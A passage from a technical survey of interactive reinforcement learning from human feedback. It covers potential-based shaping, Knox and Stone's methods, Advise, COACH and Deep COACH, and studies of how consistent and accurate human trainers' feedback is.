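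That failure led Ng, Harada and Russell to the guarantee for bonuses of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), known as potential-based shaping. The guarantee holds because the bonuses along any route cancel out. The first step adds γΦ(s′), and the second step, which the agent discounts by γ, subtracts the same amount. If the score Φ is zero wherever the task ends, only −Φ(s) remains, which depends on where the agent started and not on what it did. Every action value in a state therefore changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

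Suppose that B has a score of 1 and that A and the goal have scores of 0. Moving from A to B gives a bonus of 0.99. Moving back gives a bonus of −1, which is discounted to −0.99 because it comes one step later, so the loop now earns nothing. Going to the goal is worth 0.99 + 0.99 × (10 − 1) = 9.9, the same as without the bonuses.

A trainer's reactions rarely fit this form because she responds to actions, while Φ scores states and, in the standard result, never changes. An agent could use the highest approval it predicts in each state as Φ, but that discards most of what she has taught it, which is what action to choose in each state.

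### Using feedback to choose actions

The agent can avoid the problem by leaving the task reward unchanged and using feedback only to decide what to do next. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, compared eight ways of adding a finished approval model to Sarsa(λ), the standard algorithm they had earlier compared with TAMER, and four worked well. In the table, R̂ is the approval the model predicts, and β is a weight the designer chooses.

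| Method | How the agent uses predicted approval |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Learns from R + βR̂ instead of the task reward R |
| Q augmentation | Uses Q + βR̂ instead of Q, both to choose actions and to update its estimates |
| Action biasing | Chooses the action with the highest Q + βR̂, but updates Q from task reward alone |
| Control sharing | Takes the action with the highest R̂ with probability β, and otherwise chooses as usual |

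The task was again to drive the simulated car up the hill, with a task reward of −1 for every step before it reached the top. Knox and Stone used the approval models of two of their 19 earlier trainers, a typical one and the best one. Except in Q augmentation, β shrank by 2% after each attempt at the task, halving about every 34 attempts, so the agent eventually relied on the task reward.

Action biasing earned the most task reward over 500 attempts with both models, and control sharing came second. Most of the methods that ended up better than Sarsa(λ) were still better when Sarsa(λ) had 1,000 attempts to learn. The potential-based method, which used the highest predicted approval in each state as Φ, made little difference. Knox and Stone take this as a sign that trainers' feedback carries information about which action is better in a given state, but little about which states are better.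 They add that the trainers may have adapted to TAMER, which does not use information about states.

The starting values of Q also mattered. Designers often set them high to encourage exploration, and Sarsa(λ) did best on its own when they started at 0. But each step gives a reward of −1, so estimates that start at 0 can only fall. When the agent tried the actions the trainer had recommended, their estimates fell, which made the actions she had advised against look better by comparison. Starting the estimates at about −120 solved this.

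Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, tested the four successful methods again on the car task and on a second task, in which a cart must move to keep a pole upright. Action biasing and control sharing beat both Sarsa(λ) and the approval model alone on both tasks, in total reward and in final performance. Reward shaping made no significant difference to results on the cart task, even at the best weight they tried. Q augmentation, which changes both the choice of actions and the updates, came in between. Knox and Stone conclude that feedback helps most when it guides the agent's choices directly without changing its value estimates. However, the evidence comes from few people, since one of the researchers trained the model for the cart.

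In all these tests, the trainer had finished before the agent began to learn from task reward. A weight that only shrinks is unsuitable if she can step in at any time. Knox and Stone therefore made β rise in situations similar to those she had recently trained in, and fall slowly when she stopped. One of them acted as trainer, with three runs for each combination of task, method and starting time. That is too few for statistical significance, but every combination did better on average than Sarsa(λ). The combination closest to Sarsa(λ), control sharing on the cart with training from the 25th attempt, still earned almost twice as much reward.

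### Multiplying two policies

Advise needs no β. It works with a learner that can say how sure it is, in this case Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a range of plausible values for each Q. The program repeatedly draws one value for every action and counts how often each action comes out on top. The result is a policy π_R, which gives the probability that each action is best according to task reward. Advise multiplies it by π_F, the policy it has inferred from the trainer's labels, and rescales:

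π ∝ π_R × π_F.

Suppose the agent can move left or right. Task reward so far gives left a 30% chance of being best, and the labels give it 80%. Multiplying the estimates gives 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for left and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for right, so the agent goes left 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) = 63% of the time. If more experience of the task lowers the 30% to 1%, the agent goes left only 4% of the time with the same labels. In a state without labels, π_F is the same for every action, so the agent's choice depends only on task reward. Multiplying is the right way to combine the two estimates if their errors are independent.

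Griffith and colleagues compared Advise with three of Knox and Stone's methods on small versions of Pac-Man (a 5 by 5 grid) and Frogger (4 by 4). The researchers marked the best action in each state by hand, and a program used these marks to give labels in place of human trainers. They varied how often the program gave labels and how often the labels were correct. The table shows each method's total reward over 300 games relative to Bayesian Q-learning alone, as a share of the maximum possible. The published table appears to swap the settings for rare and unreliable labels, so the values here follow the paper's text.

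| Simulated labels | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On every step, all correct | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| On 10% of steps, all correct | Pac-Man | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| | Frogger | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| On 50% of steps, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |
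| | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| On every step, 55% correct | Pac-Man | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| | Frogger | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.00 |

Advise did best in six of the eight tests, and its main advantage is that bad labels hardly hurt it. When labels are 55% correct, each one changes the odds that an action is right by a factor of only 1.2, so Advise mostly relies on task reward. Control sharing did badly because, with the settings in this experiment, a single label was enough to let the feedback determine the agent's action, and this influence took 1,000 steps to wear off. Reward shaping ran into the looping problem. In Frogger, any human reward above 1 could make the agent loop endlessly, and in Pac-Man the agent went back and forth between neighbouring cells until the ghost came near.

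The comparison favours Advise in some ways. Advise was given the true value of C, while the other methods kept the settings that had worked best with perfect labels. Griffith and colleagues partly checked the effect of this by trying other settings for action biasing in Pac-Man. A human reward of 1,000 per label helped when 80% of labels were correct but seriously harmed performance when 55% were. The researchers also changed the games to suit their assumption of one right action, taking 10 points off all but one action where several were equally good. They had to tune the exploration setting in Bayesian Q-learning by hand for each game.

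C is easier to carry over to a new task than the other methods' settings, because it describes the trainer and not the game. On a larger Frogger board with 33,360 states, Advise still sped up learning with its usual settings, while the other three methods made almost no difference. Their influence faded long before the agent had learned the larger board, because it faded at a rate suited to the smaller one.

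A designer still has to guess C for a real person. With 80% of labels correct, Advise gained almost nothing when it assumed 55%, and it learned faster when it assumed 100% than when it used the true value. But Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can leave the agent with a worse policy, especially if labels are rare. If C is close to 1, one mistaken label is enough to rule out the right action, and there may be no second label to correct it. Zhang and colleagues report that Cederborg and colleagues validated Advise with human trainers in 2015.

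### Labels that depend on how the agent behaves

These models all assume that a trainer judges an action the same way however well the agent is doing. In Advise, a right action has the same chance C of being labeled "right" throughout training. If a trainer instead praises whatever is better than usual, her early and late labels mean different things, and adding them up gives the wrong answer about which action is right.

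Suppose the trainer of the dog that has to touch a circle on the wall says "right" five times when it goes near the wall. She then starts to require the touch itself, and says "right" three times when the dog touches the circle. Going near the wall has a Δ of 5 and touching the circle a Δ of 3, so with C at 0.8, Advise favours going near the wall by 16 to 1. If she stays silent when the dog only goes near the wall, those odds don't change. She has to say "wrong" three times for going near the wall before Advise favours touching the circle.

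SABL would do better at this stage if it knew that her silence meant disapproval, since four silences would be enough to put the circle ahead. Interpreting silence this way would hurt its performance later, when the dog touches the circle every time and she has stopped rewarding it. Each silence would then count against the right action, and five would outweigh the three rewards.

Some of Loftin and colleagues' volunteers trained this way. One described rewarding every correct move at first and then, as the dog improved, only some of them at random, while ignoring mistakes throughout. I-SABL would account for this trainer's later silences after correct moves, but because it fits a single habit to the whole session, it would also give less weight to her early silences, which did mean "wrong".

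## Treating feedback as a comparison with current behaviour

Researchers had often noticed that trainers gave less feedback as their agents improved, but the trainers might simply have been getting tired. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore tested whether trainers would praise a step in one case and punish the same step in another, a difference that tiredness would not explain.

The researchers asked people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green squares. They told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. Each person watched the dog make three trips and rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50. The researchers had scripted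 the dog to behave as described on the first two trips and to take the detour on the third, whatever its described ability and whatever feedback it had received.

The first step of that third trip earned an average of +9.8 from people whose dog had been bad, −18.3 from those whose dog had been alright, and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good. The average after bad behaviour differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. MacGlashan and colleagues call such feedback policy-dependent, because it depends on the agent's current policy as well as on the action. TAMER, Advise and SABL all treat feedback as independent of the current policy. The responses varied widely within each group, though, and people may have reacted partly to the label the researchers had given their dog.

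### How an advantage can change sign

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that a trainer's feedback resembles the advantage, A = Q − V. Suppose crossing the green squares is worth 2, the detour 6 and the shortest route 10. If each dog always takes its usual route, V is the value of that route.

| Dog's usual route | V | Advantage of crossing the green | Advantage of the detour | Advantage of the shortest route |
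|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the green (bad) | 2 | 0 | +4 | +8 |
| Detour (alright) | 6 | −4 | 0 | +4 |
| Shortest route (good) | 10 | −8 | −4 | 0 |

The detour is always worth 6, but its advantage falls from +4 to −4 as the dog improves. Once the dog has fully adopted a route, that route's advantage is 0, because V equals the route's value. The advantage approaches 0 gradually. For example, when the dog takes the shortest route 90% of the time and the detour 10% of the time, V is 9.6, so the shortest route's advantage has fallen to 0.4.

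People praised the detour after bad behaviour and punished it after good behaviour, which fits two of its three advantage values. After alright behaviour the advantage is 0, but people gave the most negative feedback in that case. They may have been comparing the dog with what they wanted it to do next. The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on current behaviour, but weaker evidence that it equals the advantage.

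A practical argument also favours the advantage. Textbooks on behaviour modification teach trainers to praise an action less as the learner adopts it, to react more strongly to larger changes, and to praise a mediocre action while it is an improvement but punish it later. MacGlashan and colleagues show that feedback equal to the advantage follows all three rules. A trainer who follows them has less to do as the agent improves, and never has to announce that training is over.

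### The COACH update

COACH stands for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, the actor is the policy, and the critic is a part of the program that estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. In COACH, as Poole and Lee put it, the human replaces the critic.

The update starts from a standard result about policies with adjustable parameters θ. If ρ is the discounted reward that a policy earns on average, the direction that increases it fastest is

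∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s,a) Q(s,a),

where d(s) measures how often the policy visits state s, with later visits counting for less. An agent can't compute this sum for every state and action, but it can estimate it from the ones it experiences. Since it takes action a with probability π(s,a), it divides by that probability to avoid counting common actions too heavily. One step then gives the estimate

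Q(s,a) ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a).

Subtracting V(s) from Q(s,a) leaves the average of these estimates unchanged. The probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, so any change that makes some actions more likely makes others less likely by the same total, and the terms with V(s) cancel. The advantage can therefore take the place of Q. COACH replaces the advantage with the trainer's feedback f:

θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a).

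For the guarantee to hold, the trainer's feedback must on average equal Q(s,a) minus an amount that can vary between states but not between actions in the same state. Mistakes that average out do no lasting harm, and neither does being equally generous about every action in a state. Under the usual technical assumptions, COACH then converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. But Q depends on what the agent will do next, so to meet this condition exactly she would have to "peer inside" the learner, as MacGlashan and colleagues say. In practice she can only estimate its policy from its actions.

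*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* points out that the formula for ∇ρ gives later visits less weight, but COACH gives an update at the tenth step as much weight as one at the start. If the feedback is ordinary task reward, the agent behaves as if γ were 1. Suppose going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 and then nothing. Going right is better whenever γ is below 0.6, but COACH learns to go left. The paper's variant, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γ to the power t, where t is the number of steps so far. It converges when the feedback is task reward, advantages, or 1 for a correct action and 0 for a wrong one, provided the trainer is consistent. The correction matters only if the trainer cares less about later results.

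### Early praise and late corrections

COACH can handle the trainer who praised a dog first for going near the wall and then for touching a circle on it. Suppose the agent keeps a preference θ for each of these two actions and chooses each with probability proportional to e^θ. Praising an action that the agent takes with probability π then raises the preference for that action by α(1 − π) and lowers the other preference by the same amount.

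With a learning rate α of 1 and equal preferences at the start, five rewards for going near the wall raise the probability of doing so from 50% to 91%. The fifth reward adds only two percentage points because the agent is already doing what the trainer wants. Three rewards for touching the circle then raise the probability of touching it from 9% to 80%. With the same eight labels, Advise favoured going near the wall by 16 to 1. The result depends on the learning rate, and at 0.1 the agent would still slightly prefer going near the wall.

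But the factor (1 − π) also weakens punishment. If the agent takes a wrong action 99% of the time, each punishment at first changes the preferences by only 0.01, and the trainer would need about 50 punishments to make the two actions equally likely. Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020), in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, predicted this problem but did not test it. Their method omits the factor, so each piece of feedback changes the preference for the action by a fixed amount. In this example, five punishments would be enough.

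### Real-time COACH on a robot

MacGlashan and colleagues adapted the algorithm for a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, and called this version Real-time COACH. It used the preference update without the (1 − π) factor, which they say made the robot respond faster. It handled late and infrequent feedback with the six-step delay and the eligibility traces described earlier.

The program used one of two traces, depending on which button the trainer pressed. The trace for +1 and −1 gave most of the credit to the last second or two, but the trace for +4 faded by only 0.01% per step. At 30 actions a second, an action from two minutes earlier still received about 70% of full credit. The +4 button therefore rewarded almost everything the robot had done in the session, while +1 mainly rewarded its most recent actions. The trainer had no equivalent way to punish a long sequence.

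One of the researchers trained the robot to do five things with a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top:

- approach the ball when it was far away and back off when it was near
- back away from the ball when it was near and turn away when it was far
- follow the ball
- go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder
- go to the cylinder

Each behaviour took less than two minutes to train, including checking that it worked. As the behaviour improved, the trainer praised it less and concentrated on the parts that still needed work.

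The last two behaviours required more planning. To get the robot to go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder, the trainer taught it to approach the ball and turn away once it was close, then to do the same with the cylinder. When both were in view, it went from one to the other. For the last behaviour the trainer used lure training, in which an animal learns to follow an object that is then used to lead it through something harder. The robot learned to follow the ball, followed it to the cylinder, and received +4 for the whole sequence of turning, approaching and stopping. After that it went to the cylinder without the ball to lead it.

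TAMER, using the same image features, learned the first three behaviours but not the last two. Learning about the cylinder disturbed what it had learned about the ball, so it drifted off course on the way back. This is related to the problem that let a single weak reward undo a behaviour on the same robot. Lure training failed because this version of TAMER gave credit only to actions from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before a press, so the trainer couldn't reward a long sequence. That failure is evidence that long traces help, but not that feedback should be treated as an advantage.

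MacGlashan and colleagues describe these results as qualitative. They report no repeated trials, and their only trainer understood the algorithm and deliberately gave the kind of feedback it was designed for. The study shows that COACH can learn quickly on a real robot from a skilled trainer, but not that most people could train it.

### What happens when the feedback doesn't fit

The published version of the paper also includes a simulation in which a program gave the feedback. The agent had to cross an 8-by-5 grid without taking the direct route, which ran through six cells it was supposed to avoid. The researchers ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times.

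| Feedback from the program | Q-learning | TAMER (simplified) | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward: +5 at the goal, −1 in a forbidden cell | Learned the task | Sometimes failed to learn | Poor without a trace; reasonable with one, but slower than Q-learning |
| The same, plus +1 for each correct move | Poor, because it went in circles to collect reward | Slightly better than COACH | Good |
| The exact advantage of each move | Mostly poor; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 attempts | Very poor at first; 29% of runs never improved | Best of the three |

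COACH was never the best with the two kinds of feedback that suited the other algorithms, but with a trace it worked adequately with all three kinds. A designer who doesn't know how people will give feedback might prefer that to the best result with one kind.

The simulation is less informative about TAMER, because MacGlashan and colleagues used a version that added each piece of feedback to a running total. In that version, early praise for a mediocre move counts permanently, whereas in the original TAMER, newer feedback gradually replaces it. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm*, TAMER used its normal update on a 10-by-10 grid and still had difficulty learning from advantages. Q-learning learned well from them on the same grid, so the size of COACH's lead seems to depend on the task and settings.

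### Deep COACH

COACH's robot used image features that researchers had designed for two coloured objects. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, wanted an agent to learn from ordinary images, in the video game Minecraft. Like Deep TAMER, their Deep COACH learns from the output of a fixed image-compression network. (*Deep COACH* is also the name of an unrelated method in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022), in which a person corrects the robot's actions instead of judging them.)

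Each time the trainer responds, Deep COACH stores the steps since her last response, up to ten. At every step of the game, it draws 16 of these stored sequences at random and learns from them again. The agent's policy has usually changed since then, so the program multiplies each action's contribution by the action's current probability divided by its probability when the agent took it. This corrects for changes in how often the agent takes the action, but not for changes in the trainer's standards, so outdated praise can mislead Deep COACH as it can Deep TAMER.

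Another change makes the agent easier to redirect. A term in the update pulls the action probabilities towards being equal, which keeps any one of them from getting too high. A few presses from the trainer can then change which action is most probable. The agent always takes that action, so she sees the effect immediately. If it chose at random among nearly equal actions, its behaviour would look erratic and she wouldn't know what to judge. Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge that the theory behind the update requires random choices.

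Two of the researchers trained the agent on two tasks in a square room. In five trials they taught it to find a gold block in the middle, and in three they taught it to walk clockwise around the edge. Training took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 pieces of feedback. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but often stopped on its way around the room.

Plain COACH did badly on both tasks. It sometimes became "locked" into repeating a single action, and no amount of feedback could change this. Najar and colleagues later predicted this difficulty, although Arumugam and colleagues suspected a different cause, that the agent had to go directly from a complex image to a choice between three actions. Deep COACH had occasional lapses too, cutting through the middle of the room when learning from stored feedback overwrote part of what it knew. It nearly always recovered after a few more updates,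 whereas some of Deep TAMER's lapses were permanent.

The trainers gave feedback less often as the agent improved, and had almost stopped by the end of the walking task. In the search for the block, most of their feedback was punishment for early mistakes, unlike the feedback of most trainers in earlier studies. But these trainers knew how the algorithm worked, so their habits are weak evidence of how other people would train the agent.

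In *CANDERE-COACH*, Li, Das and Taylor (2024) tested how wrong feedback affects Deep COACH. A program gave positive feedback on each action that matched an expert policy and negative feedback on every other action, and the researchers reversed up to 40% of this feedback at random. In a pole-balancing task with unlimited feedback, the agent still learned when 40% of the feedback was wrong, though slowly. With limited feedback, it did much worse and eventually lost what it had learned. The same happened in a spacecraft-landing task.

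Their remedy is a second network that predicts the verdict for each action. It sets aside the feedback that fits its predictions worst and reverses some of it. When 30% of the verdicts were wrong, this version did clearly better than Deep COACH in all three tasks that Li and colleagues tried. It had to be given the error rate, and in the main tests it also started with a small set of correct verdicts.

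The remedy assumes that each action in a given state has only one correct verdict, which conflicts with the idea behind COACH. A trainer who praises the detour from a beginner but punishes it from an expert would seem to be making mistakes, and the filter might reverse the change of judgement that COACH was designed to use. These experiments couldn't reveal the problem because the program that gave the feedback never changed its standards.

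### Do people judge against the agent's current behaviour?

More recent evidence suggests that trainers' standards shift. *Pref-GUIDE* analysed recorded feedback from 50 people in three games and found that the same person could rate similar behaviour very differently at different times in a session. It attributes this to people rewarding an agent for exploring at first and later expecting it to head for the goal. The pattern was weaker in the simplest game, and the analysis didn't test whether ratings fell because the agent had improved. Distraction or fatigue could also explain some of the variation.

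*Pref-GUIDE* handles changes in a trainer's standards by comparing ratings only within periods of about five seconds, on the assumption that standards hardly change in so short a time. This still treats feedback as a comparison but doesn't require the baseline to be the agent's current policy, so it would work equally well if the trainer were comparing the agent with her own expectations.

A trainer's expectations can differ greatly from the agent's policy because the trainer sees only actions. Suppose one agent takes the shortest route with probability 0.51 and the detour with probability 0.49, while another takes the shortest route with probability 0.99. If both always carry out their most probable action, as Deep COACH does, they look identical to the trainer. With the values used earlier, the advantage of the shortest route is 1.96 for the first agent and 0.04 for the second. If the trainer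 stops praising once the behaviour looks right, one or two mistaken presses could reverse the first agent's choice of route.

People also find it hard to tell whether an agent has improved. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had 280 people correct an agent's moves on a grid and, in most groups, choose between its old and new policies. The researchers warned them that an update could make the agent worse. When an update did, people who saw both policies on the board where they had corrected the agent chose the better one only 42% of the time, worse than guessing. The figure was 72.7% when the program showed the policies on a board chosen to highlight the difference.

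The study didn't test COACH directly, because the participants gave corrections rather than praise and the program switched between ready-made policies. But a COACH trainer has to make the same judgement continually and without a side-by-side view. If she believes that an agent has improved when it has got worse, she may punish actions that would improve on its current behaviour.

Some trainers may not compare an action with the agent's current behaviour. In the garden experiments, people still praised correct steps after the dog had performed perfectly for a week, when the advantage of those steps would have been zero. COACH can tolerate some of this, because praise for a correct action only makes that action more likely. It is more of a problem if the trainer keeps praising a mediocre action after the agent has learned a better one, because COACH strengthens the mediocre action too.

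Zhang and colleagues report that the kind of feedback people give varies with the task and the trainer, and that instructions can change it. They suggest that an agent could infer which kind it is receiving and adapt, much as I-SABL infers what a trainer's silence means. A designer could also ask trainers to praise only improvements, but the trainers would still need a reliable way to tell whether the agent had improved.

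## How reliable human feedback is

Trainers press the wrong key, press it too late, change their standards, get bored and look away. How much harm an error does depends on how often it happens and on whether it recurs in the same situations.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Suppose two trainers each label 70% of a robot's actions correctly. One makes random mistakes, so each of her labels has a 30% chance of being wrong. The other misunderstands how far the robot's arm can bend, and always gives the wrong label in the 30% of situations where the limit matters. For each action, the robot follows the majority of the labels it has received.

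| Labels per action | Actions misjudged with random slips | Actions misjudged with a fixed misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 16% | 30% |
| 25 | 2% | 30% |

More labels almost eliminate the effect of the slips but do nothing about the misunderstanding.

More labels also don't help if most of them are wrong. In simulations in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019), the consistency of a trainer's advice mattered much more than how often she gave it. When consistency was poor, more advice slightly lowered the agent's reward.

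*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the two kinds of error "variance" and "bias", and suggests estimating variance by asking people the same question several times. Repeating questions can't detect bias. If the two trainers labelled every action twice, the one who makes slips would give the same label both times for 58% of actions (0.7² + 0.3²), while the one with the misunderstanding would do so for every action. Finding the second trainer's errors requires comparing her labels with an outside standard, such as the task reward.

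According to *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (2022), most methods of learning from people wrongly treat them as noisy but unbiased.

### Wrong signs, and judging compared with recommending

Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often people's feedback was right. Twenty students with no background in machine learning helped an agent drive the simulated car up the hill. Ten judged the car's last action with a yes or a no, and ten recommended going left or right next. Everyone had about half a second per step to press a key or do nothing. The researchers had already explained the solution, which is to accelerate in one direction until the car stops and then turn round.

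The recommendations were almost twice as accurate as the judgements. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the judgements were probably right only a little over half the time, which is about as good as guessing. The people judging also showed the usual bias towards praise, with 66% of their verdicts positive.

The participants knew the solution, so ignorance probably doesn't explain their errors. Bignold and colleagues suspect that they responded too late. If a press arrives one step late, a recommendation to go left is probably still correct, because the best direction rarely changes from one step to the next. A verdict on the agent's action is more likely to be wrong, because an untrained agent acts largely at random and may have done something quite different in the next step. Consistent with this, the recommenders made most of their mistakes near the middle of the valley, where the correct direction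 changes. The program didn't allow for reaction time, so spreading credit over earlier actions might have removed some of these errors.

People who recommended actions also took part more. They gave advice on more than twice as many steps, a statistically significant difference. They also responded on almost twice the share of steps where they could have, but this difference had a p-value of 0.11, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Bignold and colleagues counted it as significant by using a threshold of 0.1146, exactly the p-value of another of their comparisons. Most people in both groups were content with how much they took part.

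The task favours recommending actions over judging them, because the trainers knew a simple rule for choosing the right action. In a game like video bowling, where people trained agents that played better than they did, the trainers' recommendations might have been worse than their judgements.

People can judge actions much more accurately if the agent waits for them. In *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2018), a robot arm pushed a cup across a table. The robot announced each push, made it, and then waited for the trainer to click "Good" or "Bad". In Advise, C is the assumed probability that a label is correct. The researchers set C to 0.9 and reported that their participants were at least about that accurate.

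### Correcting feedback that is wrong in particular situations

Li and colleagues tested their Deep COACH filter, which looks for labels that don't fit the rest, on randomly reversed labels. Such a filter can detect little when a trainer makes the same mistake every time, because the wrong labels fit with each other. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2020) describes a method called REPaIR, which compares feedback with the task reward instead. REPaIR assumes that mistakes depend on the situation, as when a trainer doesn't know the limits of a robot's joints.

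For each action and the feedback it received, REPaIR records the highest total reward from any attempt that included them. It then rescales this total, R, to a number from 0 to 1:

score = (R − lowest recorded total) / (highest recorded total − lowest recorded total).

Trust in praise equals the score, and trust in punishment equals 1 minus the score. The program keeps feedback with high trust, reverses the sign of feedback with very low trust, and ignores anything in between. The reasoning is that an action can't be disastrous if it was part of a very successful attempt.

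Suppose the recorded totals range from −20 to 80, and the trainer has punished an action. With the thresholds the researchers used for Advise, the program keeps feedback with a trust of at least 0.35, reverses it at 0.05 or less, and ignores it in between. If the best attempt with this action earned 40, the score is 0.6 and trust in the punishment is 0.4, so the program keeps the punishment. If it earned 60, trust falls to 0.2 and the program ignores the punishment. If it earned 78, trust is 0.02 and the program changes the punishment to praise.

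The researchers tested this in a simulated task where the agent had to put four objects in one bin and two in another. A program gave correct feedback in a randomly chosen share of states and wrong feedback in the rest. The researchers kept C at 0.8 with the filter and compared the result with ten settings of C without it. When 40% of states received correct feedback, the filtered version beat all ten. When every state did, it beat six and lost to three. With perfect feedback, the filter did more harm to action biasing, which adds predicted approval to the action values. The filtered version of that method lost to six of the ten settings.

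The filter works mainly by limiting harm. When used with Advise, the filter clearly beat an agent that used task reward alone only if at least 60% of states received correct feedback. A test on a real robot arm found no significant difference, but there a camera system gave the feedback instead of a person, and it sometimes lost track of the cup.

REPaIR also needs a task reward that captures everything the trainer cares about. Suppose a household robot is rewarded for speed, and its owner scolds it for rushing past a child. If rushing earns the highest total reward, REPaIR could turn her scolding into praise.

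### Trainers who disagree with themselves

*From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) tested how consistently people judge the same behaviour. Ninety online workers watched 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half rated each clip good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. The second hundred clips were identical to the first, but the researchers didn't say so. Three robotics experts who tried the task beforehand didn't notice the repetition.

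People who chose between good and bad gave the same answer both times for 76.3% of clips. If their mistakes were random and equally likely on every clip, about 86% of their labels would match their own settled opinion (0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76). This estimate doesn't measure whether that opinion was right.

With scores from 0 to 10, people repeated the exact number only 25.2% of the time, but came within one point 58.2% of the time and within two points 77.7% of the time. The last figure is similar to the one for good and bad, but harder to reach by chance. Two random scores would be within two points of each other about 40% of the time, while two random choices between good and bad would match half the time. The scores therefore seem less erratic than the low rate of exact matches suggests.

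A trainer's standards can also change even when the agent doesn't. For 74 of the 90 people, the average rating changed by more than about a tenth between the two halves, rising for 48 and falling for 26. COACH treats feedback as a comparison with the agent's current behaviour, so it could explain a shift if the robot had improved, but these people were rating the same clips. Yu and colleagues suggest that they may have expected the robot to do well because the task was simple.

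Their remedy, a filter named STEADY, treats a set of scores as a mixture of two overlapping groups, one for good behaviour and one for bad. It converts each score into a good or bad label and a measure of confidence, so a score that clearly belongs to one group counts for more than a score in the overlap. Robots trained on the filtered scores learned to reach a target better than robots trained on raw scores or on simple good and bad labels.

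### Trainers who disagree with each other

Yu and colleagues also compared people who had watched the same clips. On average, a person's pattern of good and bad labels differed significantly from those of 58% of the others. When people gave scores from 0 to 10, the figure was 84%. Generous and harsh scorers may both give a 6 while disagreeing about whether the behavior was good, so pooling their raw scores mixes differences in how they use the scale with differences of opinion.

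A program can instead estimate how reliable each person is. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) simulated eight trainers whose consistency, C, ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. An agent that estimated each trainer's C as it learned did better than one that assumed 0.8 for everyone. It could also learn from trainers who were usually wrong. When a trainer with a C of 0.2 says "right", Advise's formula divides the odds that the action is right by four, and when she says "wrong", it multiplies them by four. If the agent knows that a trainer is always wrong, it can learn as much from her as from one who is always right.

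*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines estimates of trainers' reliability with a rule for requesting feedback where it should be most informative, so that the agent needs less feedback. But a single number can't describe a trainer who is reliable in most situations and always wrong in a few. And if most trainers shared a misunderstanding, a program that judged them by how well they agreed with each other would rate them as reliable.

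### When people taught better than a simulated trainer

Human feedback can have advantages over feedback from a program that makes no mistakes. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) tested the Advise algorithm with 26 volunteers who watched five-minute videos of Pac-Man games. After each move, Pac-Man stood still for a moment, and the volunteer could press one key for "correct action" or another for "bad action". On average, volunteers gave no feedback 30% of the time.

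For comparison, the researchers built a simulated trainer that used a strategy that always won. It approved every move that matched this strategy, rejected others, and gave no feedback in situations it hadn't met while learning the strategy. It judged the same videos as the volunteers. The researchers then trained new agents on each set of labels together with the game's own reward. The table shows the agents' average score over 1,000 games of learning on two boards.

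| Source of labels | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated trainer | 444 | 372 |
| People with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "could have done better" | 459 | 410 |

Cederborg and colleagues had expected the simulated trainer to do better. They found from its labels that it rejected good moves because they belonged to a different winning strategy. People may approve of several ways to win and so not discourage the agent from finding them. The simulated trainer's errors were systematic, so repeating its judgements would not have corrected them.

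The researchers calculated the uncertainty in these averages from hundreds of training runs, 30 for each person's labels. The averages are therefore precise for these 26 people, but the calculation understates how much they might differ with another group. The volunteers also judged recorded games, so their standards could not change in response to a learner's progress.

Telling people that Pac-Man would take silence to mean "no mistake" made their labels less useful. Under these instructions, they were supposed to press the "correct" key only for moves they were sure were best. An agent that ignores silence would then miss much of their approval of reasonable moves, which may explain the lower scores. Telling them the opposite made little difference.

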